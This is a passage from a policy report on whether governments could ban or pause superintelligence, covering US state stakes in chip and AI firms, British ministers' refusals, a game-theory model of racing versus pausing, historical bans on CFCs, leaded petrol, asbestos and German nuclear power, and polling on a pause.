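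Most governments play all four roles, often through the same department. The US Commerce Department arranged the government's stakes in 27 of the 41 companies listed in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. It also controls chip exports and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The department spent almost 900 times the centre's annual budget on its Intel shares.

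### What the US government owns

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has announced 43 deals that give the government shares or warrants (rights to acquire shares later). They are worth around $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal count in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An earlier version of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* listed 29 deals worth $26.5 billion. Some of the announced deals may never close. Fortune (2026) found that nine deals with quantum-computing companies looked more like term sheets (outlines of an agreement) than signed contracts.

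Mint counts 14 deals in semiconductors, though these seem to include Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which are trying to build fusion power plants. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. That stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut its value to about $41 billion. The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) names several smaller holdings, including Extropic, which designs processors for AI.

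The government has no shares in Nvidia or AMD, which design most of the chips that AI developers use. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the government instead takes a portion of their revenue from chip sales to China.

OpenAI has proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. When TIME later asked Trump about taking stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

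| Company | Business | US government's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Makes chips | 9.9% of the shares |
| GlobalFoundries, Aeluma, Extropic, xLight | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Smaller equity deals |
| Nvidia, AMD | Design AI chips | No shares, but a portion of revenue from China sales |
| OpenAI | Develops frontier AI | None yet; the company has proposed 5% |
| Anthropic | Develops frontier AI | None; no talks as of July 2026 |
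| Google, Meta, xAI | Develop frontier AI | None reported |

The table may miss a small AI company. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson and Mallaby, Patterson mentions AI as one of the sectors in the council's list of deals but doesn't name a developer.

In Peter McCluskey's model of an AI pause, described in section 5, chipmakers' shares immediately fall by 56%. If Intel's shares did the same, the government would lose about $23 billion, or a little over 1% of a year's deficit. A 5% stake in OpenAI would add to the loss. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the company's value in November, at which 5% is worth about $62 billion. The 69% fall that McCluskey estimates for AI developers would reduce that by $43 billion, but the government could afford the combined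 loss.

A much larger government stake would be harder to give up. Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Half of OpenAI would be worth $625 billion, and a 69% fall would cost the government about $430 billion. Sanders might gladly accept that loss to prevent superintelligence, but a later Congress that was using the dividends to pay for health care might not.

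Ownership seems to affect how officials behave. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. But Lutnick had another reason to help Intel, since the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips. Trump also intervened for Nvidia, in which the government owns no stake. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over the scandal described in section 6, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

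### How the US government promotes and buys AI

Congress was subsidising chipmakers before Trump returned to office. The CHIPS Act of 2022, signed by President Biden, provided about $52 billion for the industry, plus a tax credit worth about $24 billion. The Trump administration later used unspent money from that law to buy much of its stake in Intel.

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. According to Landes, the White House also obtained the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies made voluntary commitments on power supply and the cost of new infrastructure. These policies cost the government little and would be easy to reverse, at least until the data centres are built.

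The government's purchases are also small relative to the companies' revenue. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $200 million in less than two days. The Pentagon wants the best models it can get, so a ban would matter more to it than the lost Pentagon income would matter to the companies.

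Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, Common Dreams reported. He seems to have meant AI in general, but someone who refuses to slow any kind of AI is unlikely to ban the most powerful kind. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

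On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside audits and security. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. None of the published descriptions mentions a limit on what the companies may build. Opponents of a ban can point to the accord as a reason to wait, though outside auditors might find something that strengthens the case for a ban.

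### Why the British government refused

In January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, offered none, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that the government needed evidence about how the technology would develop. She also described the government's investments: more than £500 million for British AI start-ups through a sovereign AI unit, and five "AI growth zones" where data centres will be built faster. American technology companies had pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain the previous September, so much more private than public money is at stake.

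When Alex Sobel presented his bill in September, the government said it wasn't the "right approach", Figueiredo reported. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to ask Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

The government gave fuller reasons when it rejected a different proposal that month, an emergency power to shut AI systems down. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials also said any new measure had to be proportionate. The first objection applies equally to a British ban on superintelligence, but ministers have not published a comparable explanation for opposing Sobel's bill.

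It is unclear whether the British government has declined to propose a moratorium in order to protect the data centres. In the speech in which Lloyd declined to propose one, she also defended the growth programme, but she linked it to security as well as growth and argued that Britain would be safer if it had influence over who builds AI. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a ban blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce the AI bill it had promised. That phrase could refer to the economy or just to a crowded parliamentary timetable.

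Burnham's more recent statements also fit badly with a purely economic motive. At the end of November he told a committee of MPs that AI which improves itself without human direction was bringing the world to a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he wants the G20 group of the world's largest economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency next year. Its main principle would be that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The latest Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That is about as much as the sovereign AI unit is investing in start-ups, though only part of the £500 million is for testing.

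Burnham has not proposed a ban, but his principle, applied strictly, would require a government to forbid any superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. The Sobel bill forbids systems that could defeat the state, so the two men want to prevent similar things. Burnham would rely on standards and an international agreement, while Sobel would start with the criminal law.

### Europe, the Gulf states and China

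The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including about €50 billion of public money. The EU also has the most extensive AI law of any of these governments. The law bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. So a government can promote an industry and still prohibit some of what it does, although the uses banned so far were not central to anyone's business.

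The Gulf states own stakes in the leading developers. Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor, MGX, joined OpenAI's funding round in November, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February. Abu Dhabi's state oil company has also agreed to use OpenAI's models across its operations. These governments can't veto an American law, but they could offer land, power and money to a developer that wanted to leave the United States.

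China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025, on top of a 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) chip fund from the year before. Private companies are spending on a similar scale. Alibaba's chief executive has announced investments of more than $53 billion as part of a plan to reach superintelligence. Opponents of an American ban often mention him.

### The argument from rivalry

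Governments and their supporters make two versions of this argument. One is that a ban would be futile because someone else would build superintelligence. The British government said something close to this about the shutdown power. The other, which Trump put as "whoever wins AI wins," is that a country that stopped would lose to one that continued.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied to Lord Hunt that superintelligence was probably "winner-takes-all" and that a one-sided moratorium would leave the field to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Hunt, however, had asked about an international moratorium. Markham also argued that superintelligence would be easier to build and hide than a nuclear weapon. That isn't true yet, because developers need so many chips, but it will become more plausible as training methods improve.

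But an international agreement is difficult for the same reason. Each government may fear that the other will sign and then cheat. Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, said a moratorium would be highly desirable but expected the United States to obstruct it while Trump was president.

A government that treats AI as a matter of national security may decide either to restrict it or to speed it up. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article about the British debate, argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as a security threat. Burnham's recent statements are consistent with that. But Trump also treats AI as a security question and concludes that the United States must go faster.

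### When self-interest favours stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rival states could both choose to stop for selfish reasons. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of the superintelligence, both states get −C. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that pauses develops superintelligence more slowly and with no risk.

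Suppose the rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a victory is good (C = 3). With the authors' setting for low uncertainty about who will win, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

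In the situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", a state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Both would prefer that both pause, but each has to believe that the other will. Treaties and inspections would help most in this situation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seems to see the problem this way, since he has said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

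For these equal rivals, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that both will race if C is below about 1.6, even if each expects the other to pause. The paper calls this "Preemption", and people who make the rivalry argument have this situation in mind. If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony". These thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are twice as uncertain about who will win, and to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize.

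A fourth case, "Subversion", arises when one state is far ahead. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1, because its lead lets it be careful. Its rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, since racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Above 3.7 both pause, so a large lead can make a moratorium easier. In this model, America's lead makes it more able to slow down, although Trump treats that lead as a reason not to.

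The model has a serious limitation as an argument for a ban. In it, two states that pause still build superintelligence eventually and one of them wins the prize, which is why the payoff is 0.50. Under a permanent ban, nobody wins the prize. A state that broke the ban while its rival had truly stopped would be sure to win, for an expected payoff of 0.40 in the example. The ban would hold only if both governments valued a world without superintelligence at more than 0.40. The paper therefore supports a careful international slowdown better than it supports the Sanders–Casar or Sobel bill.

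Whether governments would accept a pause also depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is. The paper's 15% estimate comes from surveys of AI researchers. If a president thinks the risk is 1% and that racing gives the same head start, C would have to exceed about 38 before he would accept even a mutual pause. He might well value human survival that highly, but he might also dismiss a 1% risk without doing the calculation.

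Public investment also affects a government's incentive to race. C measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, so a government that expects larger profits from winning has a lower C and more reason to race. The Gulf funds have a smaller W than most, because they own shares in American developers and would still make money if the United States won. The model leaves out what countries earn from AI before anyone reaches superintelligence. It also leaves out elections, which may lead a president to care more about growth this year than about a disaster ten years away.

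Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Burnham's statement in November is better evidence for their view.

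### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried having one agency both promote and regulate a dangerous technology. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. By the early 1970s some of the commission's scientists were questioning its assurances about the emergency systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting. Critics said the commission could not judge reactors fairly while trying to get more of them built. Congress abolished it in a 1974 law, which gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate energy research agency.

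The separation helped, but not as much as its supporters had hoped. The NRC was willing to impose costs on the industry, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. But many of its first staff came from the AEC, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. American utilities also stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, though much of that was due to high costs and weak demand for electricity rather than the new regulator.

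More recently, politicians have pushed the NRC back towards promoting nuclear power. A 2024 law required it to rewrite its mission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Splitting an agency still leaves both halves under the control of the same president and Congress.

A separate AI regulator would probably enforce a ban more faithfully than the Commerce Department, which also has to consider Intel's share price. But Congress, not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decided whether the country should have nuclear power, and Congress would also have to decide whether to allow superintelligence.

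### What an owner could control

A government that owns part of an AI company might also find it easier to stop the company. It could see confidential plans, appoint directors and vote against a dangerous project. Early nuclear policy offers some support for this. Until 1964, only the government could legally own enriched uranium and plutonium in the United States. It leased fuel to power plants, so officials knew who had the material and could refuse to supply more. Owning the chips or the model weights would be the nearest equivalent for AI, and that is very different from owning shares in Intel.

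The government's Intel stake came with no board seat. Sanders's plan would give the government voting shares and directors, which might be enough to block a training run if the directors understood what they were voting on. The Cato Institute, which opposes such stakes, reports that the Commerce Department asked a battery company, Pure Lithium, for a controlling 51% of its shares and rejected an offer of 9.9%. The company refused the request. The institute also points out that the CHIPS Act doesn't expressly allow the department to take shares in the companies it funds.

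A government doesn't need to own a company to learn about its models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models without owning any of the developers, although it depends on their voluntary cooperation. Parliament could make that cooperation compulsory.

A government that wanted a veto could get one with less conflict of interest through a golden share, a special share that lets its holder block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. A golden share in OpenAI could let the government forbid a training run without putting any dividends of its own at risk. But the president would probably decide when to use it, and the current president wants to encourage superintelligence.

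## Have legislatures banned profitable products before, and did the bans last?

Legislatures have banned profitable products before, and some of the bans have lasted. Those on chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol have each lasted about 30 years, but they took full effect only once companies had something else to sell, and both industries were far smaller than AI. Other bans have been less stable. A court threw out most of the American asbestos ban two years after regulators issued it, and the German parliament loosened its nuclear exit law, then tightened it again eight months later.

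### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-flammable compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays. Maxwell (1997) ranks Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, with nylon and Lycra among the company's most successful products. In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light.

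The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use, but their makers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon propellants or pump sprays, and many customers had already stopped buying aerosols that contained CFCs. Refrigerator makers had no such alternative. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses, the industry organised against them, and the agency dropped the plan after Ronald Reagan became president. DuPont led the opposition in this period, according to Smith (1998). It also stopped looking for substitutes, since few customers would pay more for them unless the law required it.

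DuPont later explained that it had expected ozone loss to be gradual and the science to be settled fairly soon, so it thought there was time to wait for the research. An AI company could make the same argument about superintelligence, but it only works if the harm comes slowly enough for people to notice it and stop.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. From 1986 DuPont lobbied for a binding treaty and then for a stronger one. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Six months later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* thought the decision would be good business.

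People still disagree about why DuPont changed sides. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, quotes Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, as saying that the industry supported the treaty because its patents on CFCs had run out and it could now sell newer, more profitable compounds. Falkner (2005) also argues that companies' strategies helped shape the treaty. But DuPont took a risk, because its officials thought substitutes for the main refrigeration uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Its announcement also came days after an international panel of scientists reported ozone loss far beyond Antarctica. The financial risk was limited because CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

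DuPont still wanted to decide how fast production ended. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. Rich countries stopped almost all production at the start of 1996 without the disruption DuPont had predicted.

Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. In 2018 scientists sampling the air found that someone was making CFCs illegally. They later traced much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there intervened. An illegal AI training run would leave no trace in the air, though a large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide.

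### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. In November 1973 the EPA ordered them to reduce the average lead content in steps, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 in 1978 (EPA, 1973). The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued.

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and the EPA and Ethyl disagreed about how much proof this required. In January 1975 a panel of three judges ruled for Ethyl by two votes to one. The full court set that decision aside in March, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records, and in 1976 it upheld the EPA's rules by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that danger means a risk of harm, so the agency could act before it had proof that petrol had made anyone ill. The case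 for banning superintelligence also depends on the view that governments can act on a risk before there is proof of harm.

Ethyl also had a more powerful industry against it. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet pollution limits, and lead ruins converters. Most new American cars had them from 1975, so Ethyl's market shrank as drivers scrapped older cars. Refiners had to make unleaded petrol for the new cars anyway, and they could do so without great expense.

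The Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits in 1981. Blood tests from 1976 to 1980 had shown that the average American's lead level fell by more than a third as refiners used less lead, and in 1982 the EPA tightened the limits instead. Small refiners, many of which lacked the equipment to do without lead, challenged the new rules in the D.C. Circuit in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). Large refiners had already paid for that equipment and had little reason to want smaller competitors excused.

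In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol by another 90%, at an estimated cost of $600 million a year. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1990, with effect from 1996. By then refiners had cut their use of lead by more than 99%, so there was little leaded petrol left to ban. Small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and inhaling it can cause cancer. American industry used 803,000 tons in 1973, according to *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). The EPA began work on restrictions in 1979 and in 1989 issued a rule that would have phased out almost all asbestos products by 1997.

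Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the EPA's archives to explain why this took ten years. A manufacturers' trade group and the Canadian embassy privately lobbied the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations. The embassy was protecting a government investment, because Quebec owned a large stake in asbestos companies. The office held up the EPA's proposals for nearly two years, arguing that workplace safety rules would be enough, and gave way only after congressional investigators exposed what it had done.

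The manufacturers then went to court. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk adequately. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith (1991) found that the agency had compared a total ban only with doing nothing further, without working out how many lives a milder rule would save. It had also refused to assess the dangers of substitutes, although some caused cancer and asbestos-free brakes might have caused more crashes.

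The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or between $2 million and $5.4 million per life. In today's money, that is roughly $6 million to $14 million, close to the $10 million per life that American regulators now use. But the court looked at each product separately, and banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also counted only the lives saved in the next 13 years, though asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. Rothschild concludes that the agency could have justified the ban if it had put a monetary value on more of the benefits, but its officials disliked doing that on principle.

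The EPA never reissued the ban, and only a few products, such as flooring felt, remained illegal. Asbestos nearly disappeared from American industry anyway. Use had fallen by more than 90% from its peak before the EPA issued the 1989 rule, and by 2025 it was down to 50 tons. Flanagan attributes the decline to health and liability concerns. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because so many people were suing it. Lawsuits might restrain companies whose AI does limited damage, but nobody could sue after the kind of catastrophe a superintelligence ban is meant to prevent.

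In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test. Rothschild writes that Republicans agreed to a stronger law because chemical companies wanted federal rules to override state ones, after states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemicals. AI companies also want preemption, which could give supporters of a ban something to trade.

EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) then banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. Three companies, with eight chlorine plants in total, still used the raw fibre. Converting the plants would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, though the agency expected the companies to do it eventually even without a ban. Preventing the cancer cases it could put a value on was worth only about $6,000 a year. A ban with those figures would probably have failed in 1991, but the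 amended law requires the agency to ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

In June 2025, under President Trump, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the ban. The process would take about 30 months, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*, but the agency abandoned the plan three weeks later. On 19 November 2026 an appeals court dismissed the remaining challenges because none of the challengers had shown that the rule harmed them, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. The ban is therefore in force, but no court has ruled on its merits. Most of the plants have until 2029 to comply and the rest until 2036, which gives later administrations time to change the ban.

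Other bans under the amended law look less secure. In September the same court struck down a rule against most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, finding that the EPA had not properly supported a near-complete ban or assessed the alternatives (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*).

Congress does not have to meet these tests when it writes a prohibition into a statute, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. A company challenging such a ban would have to argue that it was unconstitutional. But the new department's detailed rules could fail in court, as the asbestos rule did, if officials had not seriously considered milder measures. Regulations made under ControlAI's British draft could fail for the same reason.

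### German nuclear power

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest case to a ban on an industry that still had years of profit ahead. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to end nuclear power, and parliament passed the phase-out law in 2002. The law banned new plants and capped the total electricity each existing reactor could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The utilities accepted this partly because the government promised not to disrupt the plants in the meantime.

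Germany's nuclear utilities also had time to wait for a friendlier government. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the Free Democrats in 2009, and the utilities campaigned for longer operating lives for their reactors. In August 2010 their chief executives joined other prominent Germans in signing newspaper advertisements that warned against a hasty exit from nuclear power. Parliament voted that October to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In return, the government expected a new tax on nuclear fuel to raise about €2.3 billion a year.

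On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident made German voters much more frightened of their own country's reactors, although these were no more dangerous than they had been in October. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down temporarily. Later that month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state the Christian Democrats had governed for almost 60 years. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

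The utilities sued. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the exit but ruled that they deserved compensation for some of their losses. These included money spent on the plants between the extension and the accident, when the utilities had good reason to expect the reactors to keep running. The Swedish company Vattenfall, which part-owned two of the plants, also took Germany to international arbitration and demanded more than €4 billion. In 2021 the government settled all the claims for €2.4 billion, most of it for Vattenfall and the German company RWE. The state also had to refund about €6 billion of the fuel tax, because the court found that parliament had no power to impose it.

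Part of the compensation was for parliament's policy reversal rather than for the nuclear exit itself. If parliament had kept the 2002 law, the utilities would not have invested in the belief that their reactors would run for another 12 years. A legislature that banned superintelligence, repealed the ban and then reinstated it might similarly owe money to companies that had invested while the ban was repealed.

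Germany replaced the lost electricity with renewable power, but it also burned more coal than it would have if the reactors had kept running. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, the government kept the last three reactors open for a few extra months, until 15 April 2023.

### How AI compares in size

The figures below measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. The AI figure is for the investment boom described in section 3.

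| Industry | What the figure measures | Amount | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1988 | Annual sales, possibly including sales abroad | $2.7 billion | 0.05% |
| Leaded petrol, 1986 | Annual cost of the 1985 cut | $0.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Asbestos, 1989 | Total cost of the ban over 13 years | $0.45–0.8 billion | 0.01% of one year's GDP |
| German nuclear power, 2010 | Annual output at wholesale prices | €6 billion | 0.25% |
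| US AI boom, 2026 | Annual investment above the earlier average | $380 billion | 1.2% |

Relative to the economy, the AI boom is about five times as large as German nuclear power was and more than 20 times as large as the CFC market. Annual CFC sales, adjusted for inflation, were smaller than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Ordinary savers also had far less at stake in the earlier bans, because none of the older products supported a large share of the stock market. A ban that covered only superintelligence would not end the AI boom, so the comparison applies better to the broad Sanders–Casar bill than to a narrow one.

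### Banning a product that nobody has made

Legislators could see the harm that most of these products did. Doctors had counted the asbestos workers with cancer and measured the lead in children's blood. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody can measure the harm from it.

The aerosol ban is the best precedent for acting on a prediction, since regulators imposed it seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But chemists could test parts of Molina and Rowland's theory in a laboratory, and the companies that filled aerosol cans lost very little by switching. Researchers who warn about superintelligence can test much less of what they predict, and they are asking companies to give up far more.

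Under a narrow ban, AI developers would be in a similar position to DuPont. They could keep selling their existing models, which might even hold their value longer if no competitor could release a far better one. But while DuPont's customers could eventually buy refrigerators that worked as well as the old ones, a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage can't get that advantage from a weaker model. Under the broad bill, developers might lose their existing products too, and would then be more like the Ethyl Corporation, which went to court to protect its main business. But a ban's supporters have no ally like the carmakers, who needed unleaded petrol to sell their cars.

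### Bans that failed

Anyone who looks for historical bans will mostly find products that governments eventually banned. A fairer sample would include alcohol, which the United States prohibited in 1920 and legalized again in 1933. It would also include New Zealand's 2022 law against ever selling tobacco to anyone born after 2008. A new government repealed that law in 2024, before the sales ban took effect, and its finance minister had said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Many other proposals must have failed to reach a vote and been largely forgotten. Four well-known cases therefore can't show how often bans succeed, or whether a good substitute is enough for a ban to succeed.

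Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, because the product and the companies stay the same. American regulators banned CFCs in aerosols but failed two years later to restrict them in refrigeration. Only aerosols had substitutes, which probably explains much of the difference, though the change of president also mattered. The German evidence is stronger, because the same parliament voted to extend nuclear power in October 2010 and to end it in June 2011, and the main change in between was the accident at Fukushima. This fits Fred Block's view that a crisis can free a government from its usual fear of upsetting business. It also suggests that a serious AI accident, even one abroad, could do more for a ban than years of campaigning.

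A ban is also more likely to last if it is physically hard to undo. The owners of Germany's last reactors have begun to dismantle them, so a government that repealed the exit law would have to spend years and billions of euros building new ones. A ban on superintelligence would leave the chips, data centres and researchers in place, so a company could start training again within weeks of repeal.

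## Do voters care enough to outweigh industry money?

Voters care enough about data centres to beat the industry, at least when they can vote on the issue directly. In November 2026 they chose restriction in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Most Americans also tell pollsters they want superintelligence stopped or delayed, but there is little evidence that many would choose a candidate for that reason.

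### What Americans say about a ban

Roussel and colleagues report that a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group (see section 8), found that 64% of Americans believe superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable", and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. Because of the word "until", people can agree with this statement whether they expect proof of safety within three years or think proof is impossible. The figure shows support for a pause with a demanding condition, which is weaker than support for a permanent ban. The institute's poll predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinion may have hardened since.

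Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely US voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal within a week of its announcement, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But the poll asked about the pause and the ban together, so people who liked only one had to accept or reject both.

A few days later, Politico asked only about a pause. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Politico's pollster, the London research firm Public First, is unrelated to the American funding network of the same name in section 7.

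A survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligence without mentioning a pause, and over half opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But people who oppose what a company is doing may not support 20-year prison sentences for its engineers.

Support is highest for the vaguest goal. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sanders could use that result to argue for his bill, and an AI company could use it to argue for outside audits.

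| What the poll asked about | Pollster or sponsor | Who answered | For restriction | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | Future of Life Institute, by May 2026 | Americans | 64% | |
| A pause and a permanent ban together | Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | 68% | 25% |
| A pause | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | 48% | 31% |
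| Companies building superintelligence | Bryson Gillette, October 2026 | Voters | Over half | |
| Government keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | About 80% | |

The package polled 20 points higher than the pause, partly because fewer people were undecided about it. In Politico's poll on the pause, 22% didn't know, while about 7% took no side in the Data for Progress poll on the package. Among people who took a side, 61% wanted the pause and 73% wanted the package, a gap of 12 points. Likely voters may also differ from adults in general, and a specific bill may appeal to people who would hesitate over an open-ended pause. More Americans seem to favour a pause than oppose one, but the margin depends heavily on the question.

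### Whether the support would survive an argument

In a real campaign, opponents of a ban would talk about China, jobs, pensions and cures for disease. A pollster can imitate this by asking half the respondents a plain question and giving the other half the opposing arguments first. The published results from these polls don't include such a test or show how support changes when people hear what a ban might cost. We therefore don't know how the nurse from section 4 would answer if a pollster told her that a pause could take $16,700 off her retirement savings.

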